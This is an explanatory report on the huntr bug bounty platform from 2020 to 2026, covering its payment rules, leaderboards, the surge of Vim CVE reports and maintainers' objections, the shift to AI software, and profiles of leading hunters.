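# huntr's bug bounty hunters: rankings, leading researchers and pay, 2020 to 2026

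## How huntr paid and ranked its researchers, and how many there were

Huntr is a website that paid independent researchers to report security flaws in open-source software from 2020 to mid-2026. Adam Nygate, the founder of 418Sec, started it in 2020 as huntr.dev, and it took reports on any project hosted on GitHub. Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells AI security tools, announced on 8 August 2023 that it had bought huntr and would limit it to software used for AI. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, became the owner in July 2025. Huntr closed its open-source programme to new reports on 30 June 2026 and turned to prize contests.

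### Bounties, severity and CVEs

A bug bounty is a payment to an outside researcher for a valid report of a security flaw. Researchers who submit reports to huntr are called hunters. Each report also involves a maintainer, the person who runs the open-source project and decides what goes into its code.

*BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real bounties, uses a huntr report as an example of what hunters write. The report was about Lunary, an open-source tool for monitoring AI applications, and its title described a bug that let a user delete any organisation's project. The hunter named the file, the lines and the version, then explained how to reproduce the bug by creating two accounts, switching to the second and sending a particular request. Anyone with a copy of Lunary could follow these steps and check whether the project was deleted.

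Someone has to check whether each report is valid and how serious the flaw is, which is called triage. This is slow because reports are often unclear or incomplete, and the correspondence between hunter and checker can run for weeks or months. The checker also decides whether the flaw's severity is low, medium, high or critical. This rating is usually based on CVSS, a standard score out of ten that reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage they could do. Because the bounty partly depends on severity, hunters have a reason to overrate their own findings. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) quotes one maintainer who said people would "just check off all the maximums" to see whether it worked.

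A valid flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identification number that lets anyone using the software look up the problem. Huntr was one of the organisations authorised to issue CVEs and, by Protect AI's account, the fifth largest of them in the world in 2022. The prospect of a CVE could give a hunter good reason to submit a report that paid very little. Dan McInerney, who triaged reports for the company, said in Protect AI's *AI Threat Research*, a 2024 podcast episode, that CVEs on a résumé "look phenomenal" to security employers.

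### From submission to payment

Huntr changed its rules and review deadlines over the years. The steps below follow its *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025, when the programme covered only AI software.

The hunter chose a project from huntr's list and filled in a form that only the hunter, the maintainers huntr contacted and the site's administrators could read. Huntr asked for a proof of concept (a working demonstration, such as a short script), which the hunter had to run on their own installation of the software. Attacks on other people's live websites and flaws in test code did not count. Huntr also listed many minor faults, such as missing limits on repeated requests, that it would normally mark as informational unless the maintainer wanted them validated.

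Huntr then invited the maintainer to accept or reject the report. If the maintainer didn't answer, huntr's staff decided within 45 days, and they marked the report as informative if it had no clear real-world impact. If the report was accepted, the hunter received a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE. Maintainers could decline the CVE, and huntr generally complied, but it kept the right to overrule them when a flaw put many users at risk.

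Huntr paid a second bounty to whoever fixed the flaw, once the maintainer had confirmed which code change fixed it. Huntr encouraged maintainers to write the fix themselves, but the hunter could also offer one.

A report entered the queue for publication 90 days after submission, unless the maintainer had asked for more time on reasonable grounds. Huntr paid hunters once a month, typically on the 25th, through the payment service Stripe Connect, which first checked their identity. Huntr could not pay hunters in countries that Stripe did not serve, so it offered to donate their money to charity. It barred residents of countries under US sanctions from taking part.

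*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) gives an average of 85.7 days between a hunter reporting a flaw in AI software and huntr disclosing it. About four in five reports took between one and three months. The average probably reflects the 90-day publication rule as much as the speed of review, and a hunter may have had a decision well before disclosure.

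### The owner paid, the maintainers checked

In an ordinary bug bounty programme, a company invites hunters to test its own products, pays for the flaws they find and has its own staff check the reports. Huntr's owner instead paid for flaws in other people's software, and those people did much of the checking, mostly without pay.

The sums were small while huntr still covered all of GitHub. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, read 1,000 randomly chosen reports by hand to record what each had paid, because their software could not extract the amounts. The results were as follows:

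| Average bounty | Report with a CVE | Report without a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| For finding the flaw | $56.67 | $54.89 |
| For fixing it | $4.95 | $9.18 |

The sample came from a pool that also held some reports from HackerOne, a larger bounty platform, so the figures only approximate huntr's own. For comparison, the paper cites an average bounty of $1,000 across HackerOne as a whole. In the earlier years, a CVE made almost no difference to the finder's reward. The reward for a fix was very small, and 234 of the reports had none. Protect AI later paid far more for flaws in AI software.

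Maintainers were also poorly equipped to do the checking. Of the 51 huntr users who answered the first survey by Ayala and colleagues, 38 had no background in security and 29 ran projects without sponsorship or public funding. A second group of 90 maintainers, some of whom had used other bounty programmes, rated how troublesome different parts of the work were. The researchers used these ratings to give each problem a weight. The weights add up to one, and the chance that one problem outranks another is its weight divided by the sum of the two. Hunters who cared more about money or CVEs than about security ranked first, at 0.141, followed by pressure to review quickly, at 0.113. Duplicate reports, which hunters complain about bitterly, scored only 0.043, so a maintainer would rate the top problem as worse than duplicates about 77% of the time.

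Despite this complaint about the incentives, the same maintainers saw a good deal of value in the reports. In the first survey, 33 of the 51 listed better security among the benefits. One interviewee described a team that had neither the expertise nor the time to look for flaws until hunters started doing it. Many such projects could never have paid for this themselves. Outside funding for the bounties made the service possible for them, but it also meant they had little control over how many reports arrived.

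By 2024 Protect AI had staff triaging reports, which took some of the work off maintainers. One of them, Marcello Salvati, said on the company's podcast that he and McInerney would be the first people to look at a new report. This was evidently not enough, since two years later huntr named the burden on maintainers as a major reason for closing the open-source programme.

### Points and leaderboards

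Besides money, hunters earned points for valid reports, which counted towards a public leaderboard. Huntr kept one ranking for the current quarter and another for all time. The all-time ranking favoured people who had been submitting for years, but a newcomer could hope to win the quarterly one within months.

Hunters could also lose points. In 2023, answering questions about the move to Protect AI, huntr said it was "heavily penalizing" users who sent spam or low-quality reports, and that maintainers would soon be able to block hunters whose reputation fell below a threshold the maintainers chose. With bounties alone, a hunter risks almost nothing by sending a doubtful report, since it might earn a bounty and, if it fails, the wasted time is the maintainer's. A ranking that can fall gives the hunter something to lose, at least if they care about their rank. When the 90 maintainers rated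 the features of bounty platforms, they found points for valid reports the most helpful and ranked help with obtaining CVEs second from last. "I care about the problem being solved," one maintainer told Ayala and colleagues after bluntly dismissing CVEs.

All points and ranks moved to the new site in 2023, although huntr warned that it was reworking the ranking and that positions might shift. A high place on the all-time board could therefore come from AI flaws found under Protect AI or from a long run of reports on ordinary web software before the sale, and readers could not tell which from the rank alone.

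No dated snapshot naming the all-time leaders seems to survive, and most of the remaining evidence is huntr's own publicity. Huntr's *Spotlight on taiphung217*, an undated interview from around mid-2025, profiles Phung Van Tai, a security engineer in Vietnam who reached first place on the quarterly leaderboard after five months of concentrating on AI software. Tai said there was "still a long way to go for the all-time board". He named zpbrent, haxatron and kevin-mizu as top researchers whose reports had been worth studying, but gave no order or scores. In 2026, huntr promised to preserve historical points on hunters' profiles while it rebuilt the leaderboard around contests.

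### What the public feed left out

Huntr published disclosed reports in a feed called hacktivity. The feed listed only the 100 most recent reports, with no total and no index of the projects that had reports. Anyone who wanted to see older reports had to check each project separately.

Ayala and Garcia used an automated script to collect up to 100 recent reports from each project they could identify, and by February 2025 they had 6,427. Nobody seems to have assembled a larger set, but it is incomplete. The limit of 100 leaves out older reports from any project that received more, as the text editor Vim may well have in huntr's early years. The set also includes reports marked as spam, not applicable or merely informative, so its total is not a count of valid flaws.

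Publication rules also affected which flaws appeared in the feed. In the same collection, 99.7% of the flaws in general software had been fixed, against 50.5% of those in AI software. Ayala and Garcia take the difference as a sign that AI flaws are harder to repair, but the publication rules may explain some of it. In the earlier period, according to Ayala and colleagues, a report generally stayed hidden until the maintainer had provided a fix, so unfixed flaws rarely became public. They began to appear once huntr started publishing reports after 90 days.

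### Ten thousand, fifteen thousand, sixteen thousand

Huntr's owners published several figures for the size of its community. In August 2023 Protect AI wrote of "over ten-thousand security researchers". Huntr's *Spotlight on zpbrent*, an undated profile that must have been written after the Black Hat Asia conference of April 2024, gives the number as "over 15,000 hackers and threat researchers". In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks' product documentation page *Reporting New Threats* listed over 16,000.

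None of the three totals comes with a definition. They probably count accounts, and opening an account took very little effort. In 2024 McInerney advised beginners to sign up for GitHub, log in to huntr with the same username and pick a project. Accounts from huntr.dev had moved across automatically in 2023. If so, the later totals would include people who joined to look for flaws in ordinary software and never returned, along with students who registered out of curiosity and submitted nothing. Huntr's community manager, Madison Vorbrich, mentioned students who wanted to learn, as well as professional penetration testers and software developers.

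Neither huntr nor its owners appear to have published how many people received a bounty or how many ever had a report accepted. The first figure would matter most for judging huntr as a source of income. Even if each of the 6,427 collected reports had come from a different person, those people would make up fewer than half of the 15,000 hackers and researchers that huntr advertised. The reports actually came from far fewer people, since active hunters submitted dozens each. The collection has gaps and excludes private reports, so 6,427 is not a firm upper limit, but most of the people in huntr's headline figures probably never had a report published, let alone paid for.

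## 2020 to 2023: small bounties for any GitHub project, and the flood of Vim reports

Huntr's developers introduced the site in 2020 on the AWS Open Source Blog as a bounty board for open-source code. They thought existing help fell short because scanning tools found known flaws but did not always offer a fix, and sponsors gave projects a monthly sum without asking for any particular work. Huntr would pay for finding a specific flaw and then for repairing it. At first it also kept its reports in an open database on GitHub where, according to huntr, anyone could read about a flaw and try to fix it.

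Any project on GitHub could qualify for bounties. When Ayala, Ngo and Garcia looked for maintainers to survey, they found 558 projects whose maintainers had confirmed a flaw through huntr between July 2021 and December 2023. Many of the flaws were in web software. Ayala and colleagues also read a sample of 250 bounty reports with CVEs, some of them from HackerOne, and found that about a fifth concerned cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

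Maintainers had no say in the size of bounties. According to the security policy of reNgine, a tool for scanning web applications, huntr set the bounty with an equation based on a project's popularity, impact and value to open source. Under this equation, finders received about $55 on average, and people who supplied a fix received less than $10.

### Who reported flaws in Vim

Vim is a free text editor that Bram Moolenaar maintained for more than 30 years. Its code is in C, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, so a small slip can make the program read or write in the wrong place. Hunters found a great many such slips. Huntr's *vim / vim*, the site's list of reports on the editor, has 135 dated between 16 May 2022 and 26 October 2023. They came from 32 hunters, and two of those hunters sent half of them:

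| Hunter | Reports | Accepted | Accepted with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| jieyongma | 39 | 33 | 32 |
| janette88 | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| acquykhud | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| soaarony | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 28 others | 46 | 34 | 29 |
| Total | 135 | 106 | 99 |

Of the 29 reports that failed, 14 are labelled "not applicable", five "informative" and one "duplicate". The other nine are labelled "self closed", which presumably means the hunter withdrew them.

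Going by the titles, 76 of the 135 reports were about Vim reading or writing outside a block of memory, and 27 were about it using memory it had already released. Another 13 were about null pointers (references that lead nowhere), and 14 were about other crashes or memory faults. The other five had nothing to do with memory. They included two ways to escape Vim's restricted mode and a way to run commands on Windows. All five reports were successful, but only the Windows flaw has a CVE on the list.

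Fuzzing tends to find memory errors. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until something crashes, and it needs little supervision once running. A June 2022 report, reproduced in Vulners' *Heap-based buffer overflow in function inc* (2022), appears to come from fuzzing. The hunter ran Vim under Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, and had it load a prepared file as a script and then quit. Judging by its name, "poc80min3", the file seems to have been one of a long numbered series, cut down to the smallest input that still caused the fault.

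Only two rows on the list show a payment, though huntr may also have paid for others. Jieyongma received $60 for a flaw dated 28 May 2022, and a hunter called thecrott received $95 for one dated 9 June. The same page gives the bounty for a new Vim flaw as $0 at every severity, but that may only reflect huntr's later withdrawal from ordinary software. Even at the average finder's bounty for all 33 accepted reports, jieyongma would have earned under $1,900 for about 16 months of reports. Janette88 worked faster, with 21 CVEs from reports dated within about six weeks in August and September 2022. The CVEs may well have been worth more to both hunters than the cash.

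Of the 106 accepted Vim reports, 87 were rated high severity and the other 19 medium. Only about a third of the 4,033 bounty reports that Ayala and colleagues collected from huntr and HackerOne were rated high. Either Vim was in a much worse state than other open-source software, or the ratings were a poor measure of the danger to its users.

### Coopersmith's complaint about the incentives

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer on Oracle's Solaris operating system, was among the first to question the Vim reports in public. He saw the problem both as a maintainer of open-source code and as someone who helped run a distribution (an operating system packaged with many other people's programs, including Vim). Coopersmith (2021), in *3 new CVE's in vim*, told a security mailing list on 30 September that he could not see how the flaws crossed a security boundary (the limit on what someone is allowed to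 do) in normal use. He could imagine trouble if an administrator had set Vim up to run with raised privileges, for example to edit system files.

Four days later, Coopersmith pointed out that all three reports had come through huntr. He welcomed a bounty for fixes because he was a maintainer on a project that struggled to find people to fix security bugs. But as a distributor he also saw "a mismatch with the incentives", because huntr rewarded people for accepting every bug as a security flaw. Each acceptance could add a CVE, which distributors had to deal with even if their policy was to ignore minor ones, because security auditors would see the CVE number and ask the distributor's users about it, and the users would then ask the distributor.

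The programmer Alex Gaynor (2021) replied that huntr had only made an old incentive explicit, since people already put CVEs on their résumés and in audit reports. "At least they're paying for fixes as well!" he added. Coopersmith agreed that the reporters' incentives had not changed, but said that maintainers used to have more reason to resist. Calling a bug a vulnerability often meant writing an advisory and putting out a new release, which was more work than quietly fixing the code. He said the X.Org security team, which looks after the X11 graphics system, would treat a bug that let one program cut off another's connection as an ordinary bug, because X11 already allows this.

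The money for fixes was probably too little to change maintainers' minds by itself. Coopersmith's point about effort seems more persuasive. Huntr issued the CVE and paid the finder, so a maintainer who had already fixed the bug lost very little by agreeing that it was a security flaw, while refusing meant an argument with the hunter. Ayala and colleagues found that in 98 of their 250 reports with CVEs, the maintainer had written nothing or little more than a thank-you. A maintainer who objected might not have been able to stop the CVE anyway. Huntr normally asked for permission before assigning one, except for projects in the top 40% by popularity, and Vim would surely have been among them.

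By January 2022, Coopersmith had listed 21 further CVEs for Vim, though he did not say that all of them had come through huntr. stack.watch's *Vim*, a page that tracks published flaws, counts one in 2020, 20 in 2021, 113 in 2022 and 39 in 2023. The 99 CVEs on huntr's list make up about two thirds of the total for 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the first full year after huntr stopped taking reports on ordinary software, the count fell to eight. It has since risen to 47 in 2026, so a flood of Vim reports can happen without a bounty, but the timing of the first flood closely fits huntr's involvement.

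Distributors considered these flaws minor, but they still had to read each report and decide that it could wait. Rehak (2022), in *CVE-2022-2042 vim*, recorded that Red Hat gave low priority and low severity to the flaw that had earned thecrott $95 and a rating of high. In Debian's public security tracker, the entry *CVE 2022 2522* marks another flaw with a high rating as "unimportant" and adds the note "Crash in CLI tool, no security impact". Debian wrote the same note on four of acquykhud's CVEs, in the entries *CVE 2022 2210*, *CVE 2022 2207*, *CVE 2022 2206* and *CVE 2022 2231*, and left at least three of them unfixed in one of its older releases.

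### Helmert's objection and Moolenaar's answer

John Helmert made the technical case against these reports on Vim's mailing list in December 2022, copying in Gentoo, another Linux distribution. In *huntr.dev CVEs*, Helmert (2022) used the example of CVE-2022-3520, a flaw reported by the hunter ex7l0it. To trigger it, an attacker had to persuade the victim to start Vim with an option that loads a file and runs it as a script. A Vim script can already do whatever the user can do, including deleting files or running other programs, so the attacker gains nothing from a memory error. Helmert asked whether the flaw crossed any security boundary.

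Helmert also objected to the CVE's rating, which listed a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability for a bug that let Vim read one byte too many. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-7600* (2022), an entry in the security company's database, scores the flaw at 9.8 out of ten, or critical. That score is for an attack over a network that needs no action from the victim, but here the victim has to load the attacker's file. Helmert had written to Moolenaar privately months before and got no answer, and had raised the CVE separately with huntr. Nobody answered him on the list either, even after a reminder on 31 December.

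Moolenaar did reply to a similar question from Mark Esler. Esler (2022), in *Are Huntr Vim bugs being assigned CVEs?*, asked whether huntr was intentionally labelling some Vim bugs as not eligible for a CVE and later giving them one. In January he asked Moolenaar whether every report on huntr was a security issue. "I cannot say," Moolenaar wrote. He explained that most of the problems required the user to run a Vim script, which could do harm even without a bug. Users could read a script before running it, but in practice they don't, so there was always a risk of a Trojan horse. He would have taken a flaw much more seriously if just opening a text file had triggered it, but he could not recall a huntr report of that kind.

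This is mostly a concession to Helmert's point. People do run scripts they haven't read, but fixing a memory error doesn't protect them from a malicious script. Moolenaar still fixed the bugs, and Esler thanked him for concise patches that came with tests. The work presumably made Vim more reliable, but it's much less clear whether it made anyone safer.

### Vim after Moolenaar

Moolenaar died in August 2023, and Christian Brabandt took over as Vim's main maintainer. *Add security policy* (Gallegos, 2023) had just proposed a written policy that sent people to huntr. In the discussion, Brabandt first asked whether a new huntr report was immediately visible to the public. He adopted the policy on 9 August, one day after Protect AI announced that huntr would be limited to AI software. Three weeks later he apologised for missing a report, saying he was "still trying to get a hang on how to work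 with huntr properly".

The new maintainers then worked through the backlog. Twenty reports on huntr's list are dated 2 to 5 September 2023. Eleven (55%) succeeded, compared with 83% of the other 115. Moolenaar may have left the most doubtful reports until last, or the new team may have been more willing to reject reports.

Vim now takes reports by email or through GitHub, according to LWN's *The state of Vim*, an account of Brabandt's November 2024 talk. Vim later changed its security policy (Vim's *Commit*) to ask reporters to explain why a bug is a security issue and "not just that a bug exists", and to send reports one at a time.

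### What other maintainers made of the reports

Few projects probably received as many reports as Vim, so the study by Ayala, Ngo and Garcia is a better guide to what maintainers generally thought of huntr. They ran two surveys and interviewed 17 maintainers for just under an hour each. To find the 90 maintainers who ranked the problems, they also approached 509 projects that had used other bounty programmes, so the ranking does not describe huntr alone. For the first survey and the interviews, they approached only maintainers who had confirmed at least one flaw through huntr. This excluded people who had received only junk reports, which probably makes the results somewhat too favourable to huntr.

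Low-quality reports and spam came only fifth in that ranking, behind hunters' interest in money or CVEs and the pressure to review quickly. Yet 22 of the 51 people in the first survey had mentioned them, more than any other problem. The interviews suggest why the pressure to review quickly ranked so high. One maintainer worried that a hunter who did not get a quick reply might publish or exploit the flaw. Another had seen someone announce a flaw, with the steps to follow, on the same day as the patch and just before the Christmas holidays, and had known people to publish without making contact at all.

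These experiences may also explain why the maintainers rated private disclosure as the greatest benefit, even though only four people in the first survey mentioned it. Having more people look at the code came second. Three interviewees said this had uncovered old security bugs, some of them ten years old. Another said reports had "tightened up some areas of the code" that the team had never had much time to audit. The maintainers liked the points for valid reports but wanted more ways to judge a hunter's reputation.

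Several interviews support what Coopersmith and Helmert had said about Vim. Eleven of the 17 maintainers had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity, and seven described attacks that only worked if the attacker was already an administrator. One of the seven compared such attacks to people "shooting themselves in the foot". The same maintainer had fixed a bug from a low-quality report and felt that the fix had not really improved the software. Another maintainer, who had dealt with reports from fuzzing, said the first difficulty was getting "the gist from the junk" and turning it into a test the project could rerun.

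Most of the interviewees would also have struggled to dispute a CVE. Fourteen had handled reports that led to one, yet 11 had little or no understanding of the process. One did not know that maintainers could "have a say" in it. Some maintainers who accepted everything may not have realised that they could refuse, whereas Coopersmith had assumed that they were following their incentives.

Maintainers with little security training could run into other trouble. One found a flaw so hard to fix that they removed the feature instead. Another watched a researcher attack their live system and assumed this was normal, though it is a serious breach of the usual rules. Sometimes four or five people reported the same bug at once. In one case the second report of a bug was much better than the first, with code and screenshots, but the maintainer had to credit the first hunter.

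Two interviewees said that a hunter had become an active contributor to their project. But one maintainer disliked how huntr had changed people's expectations. Hunters now came to "snoop around for a bounty", and the maintainer worried that people would expect payment even for a flaw they had reported by email.

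## 2023 to 2025: larger bounties for AI software, and the hunters who led

In September 2023 huntr moved to huntr.com and limited new bounties to a list of software used for AI. It still paid for earlier reports on other software, but only if they were validated by 30 November. Maintainers whose projects were not on the list could no longer receive reports through the site, and huntr advised them to save copies of their old reports in case they lost access. In early 2024 McInerney told Protect AI's podcast that the list had more than 100 projects.

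An ordinary web bug in one of those projects still qualified, but huntr most wanted flaws that let an attacker read or change an AI model or its training data. It said it might multiply the bounty for these by up to ten. Hunters could look up the likely amount in a calculator on the site before reporting a flaw, but huntr gave no base figure in its announcement, so it's unclear what the multiplier was worth in dollars.

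### The Transformers contest and the $1,500 ceiling

Protect AI also promised monthly contests. The first offered a $50,000 reward and focused on Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face for training and running AI models. The full announcement, which SecurityInfoWatch printed, did not specify whether one person could win all the money. Neither huntr nor Protect AI seems to have published the winners or the total paid.

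The clearest record of a payment is in the profile of Peng Zhou, who hunts as zpbrent. Huntr wrote that the contest drew him to Transformers, where he found several flaws, and that Protect AI paid him $1,500 for one it rated critical. Huntr did not say whether the money came from the contest's $50,000. Protect AI's *february vulnerability report*, from 2024, lists a flaw in Transformers that let attackers run their own code. This may be one of the flaws Zhou found.

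In June 2026, huntr still paid at most $1,500 for a source-code flaw, according to the form where hunters chose a report type. In May 2026, huntr's project page for Transformers, *huggingface / transformers*, listed bounties of $1,500 for a critical flaw, $750 for a high-severity one, $125 for a medium one and $20 for a low one. The $1,500 maximum was about 27 times the average finder's bounty in the earlier years, although this compares a maximum with an average. Ayala and Garcia confirm in their poster that AI flaws paid more than others, but they don't give amounts.

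Many AI projects offered less, or possibly nothing. In late May 2026, huntr listed 137 projects written in Python, and only 30 showed a bounty amount. Nineteen of these offered up to $1,500, seven up to $1,200, three up to $900 and one up to $500. The other 107 included well-known tools such as LangChain, Gradio and vLLM. Huntr did not explain the blanks, so a hunter who found a flaw in one of these tools may have received only a CVE. The amounts may have been different in 2024, when Protect AI was still building the programme.

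Google's bounty programme offers better evidence of the effect of higher rewards. Google roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the bugs it received before and after. The monthly average rose by about 13, or 37%, but they could not show that the higher rewards caused the overall rise. The effect on the most valuable bugs was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to harder targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined, although the total number of newcomers did not rise.

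Something similar may have happened at huntr, but it would be very hard to prove. Google raised its rewards for the same products, whereas huntr dropped most of its targets when it raised its bounties. Hunters who wanted to keep earning from huntr had to switch to AI software, regardless of the size of the bounties.

### Why hunters looked for flaws they could reach over a network

Huntr's scope rules, such as its rule on pickle files, also affected where hunters looked. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and AI developers often use it to store models. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it, so an attacker who persuades a victim to load one can take over the victim's computer. By September 2025, huntr normally marked a report as informational if it showed only that a library loaded pickle files on the user's own machine. It made an exception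 for libraries with a built-in server that let remote users upload such files.

Huntr treated other local flaws in much the same way. A flaw that let someone slip commands into a library on the user's own computer normally counted only if it could be exploited remotely or if people commonly used the library in applications that others could reach over a network. Huntr also classed errors that only stopped a local library from working as informational. It told hunters to consider whether anyone was likely to exploit the flaw in practice and whether it affected a significant percentage of the project's users. Helmert had raised a similar objection to the Vim reports, most of which would probably have failed this test.

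McInerney, a member of huntr's staff, advised beginners to start with projects that had web components, because they tended to be easier to attack, and to look closely at how they handled file uploads and downloads. Machine learning involves moving large amounts of data, so AI tools accept far more files from users than most websites do. McInerney thought that looking for memory errors in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, would take a beginner much longer. Huntr did not pay for attacks on AI models themselves at the time, and Salvati estimated that 99% of its targets were traditional web applications and network services, so hunters needed to know very little about machine learning.

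Hunters kept reporting local flaws despite the rules. The Transformers page lists 51 reports dated between mid-March and mid-May 2026, and 27 of their titles mention scripts or tools for converting models between formats. Users normally run such scripts on their own computers. Huntr closed 16 of the 27 as informative and seven as duplicates, and the other four are labelled "self closed". None of the 51 reports was successful, but valid reports from those months could still have been private, so the list may understate the hunters' success.

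### What the AI reports contained

Ayala and Garcia's 6,427 reports include flaws in ordinary software from September 2021 to September 2023 and flaws in AI software from then until February 2025. Ayala and Garcia found that these were the most common types in AI software:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Share of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 11.3% |
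| Improper access control | Do things that should require permission | 7.6% |
| Denial of service | Make the software stop responding | 5.9% |
| Command injection | Run commands on the operating system | 5.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers | 4.2% |

Path traversal usually works through a file name. If a program adds a name supplied by the user to a folder's path, the user can include "../", which means "go up one level", to reach files outside that folder. Protect AI (2024) described a flaw of this sort in MLflow, a tool for storing and tracking AI models. MLflow checked whether file paths were safe, but a remote attacker could bypass the check and overwrite files on the server. The attacker could then take over the server by replacing its login keys.

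Web developers have dealt with all five types for many years. Ayala and Garcia point out that the flaws do not match expert lists of the main risks to machine learning, such as the one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The mismatch is more likely due to huntr's rules than to experts misjudging the risks. OWASP's list includes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data, whereas huntr paid for mistakes in source code and its staff told people to look at the web components.

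The severity ratings are also weak evidence that AI software was more dangerous than other software. Of the AI flaws with a rating, 72.2% were high or critical (48.6% high and 23.6% critical), compared with 24.6% of the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database catalogued in 2022. But hunters had little reason to spend days on a medium flaw if it paid $125, and huntr marked many minor faults as informational. High ratings were also common before huntr turned to AI, since 82% of the accepted Vim reports had one.

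More worryingly, the US database had no entry for 44.4% of the AI flaws that had received a CVE. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to a period in 2024 when the agency that runs the database stopped processing new CVEs. Hunters could still list the CVEs on their résumés, but people who relied on the database for warnings would not have learned of the flaws in their software.

### Did maintainers really fix fewer AI flaws?

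Huntr used to keep unfixed flaws private, which could explain almost all of the gap between the fix rates for flaws in AI software (50.5%) and in other software (99.7%).

Maintainers of ordinary software may well have fixed more than half of their flaws, but the 99.7% fix rate among published flaws is not evidence of this, because almost any true rate could have produced the same figure. For example, if maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the valid flaws in both periods, and huntr had published every fixed flaw in ordinary software but only about one in 330 of the unfixed ones, 99.7% of the published flaws would have been fixed.

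After the sale, huntr set out to publish more unfixed flaws. One of its first goals in 2023 was to be able to disclose a flaw when the maintainer was uncooperative or did not respond, and the 90-day rule later allowed this. Some AI flaws that were unfixed in February 2025 had only just become public, and their maintainers may have fixed them later. The rule may also explain why Ayala and Garcia found that AI reports took longer to resolve.

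Protect AI gave a much more positive account. McInerney said in early 2024 that "pretty much all of them get fixed", and the company's January report that year listed eight flaws, six of them critical, which MLflow's maintainers had already fixed. The maintainers had known about them for at least 45 days. But Protect AI chose what to include in its report, and MLflow's maintainers may have been unusually responsive.

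A fair test would need every flaw huntr accepted in both periods, including the private ones, and the share that maintainers fixed within the same number of days. Huntr must have most of this data but doesn't seem to have published it. The 50.5% is probably a fair estimate for AI flaws around the time they became public, but there is no comparable figure for other software.

### The hunters that huntr chose to profile

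Huntr chose which hunters to profile and used the profiles to recruit more, ending them with an invitation to join, so they are a poor guide to the typical hunter. Three of the most detailed profiles, those of Zhou, Phung Van Tai and Arun Krishnan, omit the hunter's total earnings, and only Zhou's gives the amount of a bounty. The profiles are more useful for learning how successful hunters worked.

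Zhou is an associate professor at Shanghai University. He joined huntr in early 2021 while researching flaws in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, and liked that huntr covered nearly all open-source software. In Transformers, he looked for code that loaded pickle files. According to huntr's *Navigating AI/ML Bug Bounty Hunting*, his first report came back as "informative" because the maintainers of many AI libraries did not consider loading a local pickle file a serious flaw.

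He then looked for a way to make the attack work remotely. Hugging Face runs a public site where people share models, and it scans them for dangerous pickle files. Zhou set up two linked repositories there, one harmless and one malicious. When a victim loaded a model from the harmless repository with the standard Transformers command, code from the malicious one ran, and the scan did not prevent this. Zhou had shown that an attacker could exploit the same flaw from outside, and huntr now accepted it as critical.

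Zhou had over seventy CVEs when huntr profiled him, and now has over a hundred, according to zpbrent's website. He has also spoken twice at the Black Hat Asia security conference and published more than twenty research papers.

Krishnan, known as winters0x64, was a 20-year-old computer science student in Kerala, India. He had learned to program during the pandemic by writing cheats for an online game while skipping his online classes. He then joined his university's team for capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately insecure software. In huntr's *Spotlight on winters0x64*, Krishnan said an older student had urged him to try AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with AI models about one's own documents. He doubted he could find flaws in real software, because contest software always had a flaw to find.

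When Krishnan did read AnythingLLM's code, he recognised a pattern he had often seen in contests. It let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. He reported it, but two weeks later it was marked as a duplicate, as were his next few reports. He kept going until one succeeded, and many more followed. He works mostly by hand, starting with a project's documentation and then reading the code behind features that other people may have overlooked. He also runs CodeQL, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns. He was drawn to huntr because he could read the source code, whereas other bounty platforms had expected him to test software from the outside.

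The other hunters that huntr profiled had similar backgrounds. *Spotlight on m0kr4n3* profiles Mokrane Abdelmalek, a computer science graduate from Algiers and capture-the-flag player who found a cross-site scripting flaw in Open WebUI, another chat application. A summary on a Palo Alto Networks site describes Tong Liu, who hunts as Lyutoon, as a PhD candidate. Most of these people were studying or had another job, and nothing in the profiles suggests that any of them made a living from bounties.

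### What five days' work on MLflow could pay

Tai, who hunts as taiphung217, had finished top of his class in information security in early 2025 and was working at OneMount Group, a Vietnamese technology company. He told huntr he first came across the site in 2023. He used automated tools, including the fuzzer AFL++, but more often he read old reports on a project and checked whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere in its code. He aimed to find a few serious flaws rather than many small ones.

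His work on MLflow is the best example. After about three days, he found a path traversal flaw. He could have reported it then, but he spent two more days on it and worked out how to write files anywhere. That let him run his own code on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

Huntr did not say what it paid him, and the rate for MLflow at the time is uncertain. On 22 May 2026, about a year later, huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* offered $0 at every severity. Two days after that, huntr's list of programmes still gave MLflow a ceiling of $1,500. The amounts for Transformers are probably the best available guide to what a flaw in a major AI project could earn:

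| Severity | Bounty for Transformers, May 2026 | Per day for five days' work |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $1,500 | $300 |
| High | $750 | $150 |
| Medium | $125 | $25 |
| Low | $20 | $4 |

At these rates, Tai could have earned at most $300 a day. The two extra days spent making the path traversal flaw critical would have been well worth it. If the flaw alone had been rated high, he would have earned $750 in the first three days and another $750 in the last two. If it had been rated medium, the last two days would have added $1,375.

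But $300 a day counts only the days that led to a successful report. If only one in three five-day searches had earned a bounty, the average would have fallen to $100 a day before tax. Krishnan's early duplicates show how easily a hunter could find a real flaw and still earn nothing. That makes huntr a doubtful source of steady income, though $100 would buy much more in Vietnam or Kerala than in Seattle. For Tai and Krishnan, the CVEs and the experience were probably a large part of the reward.

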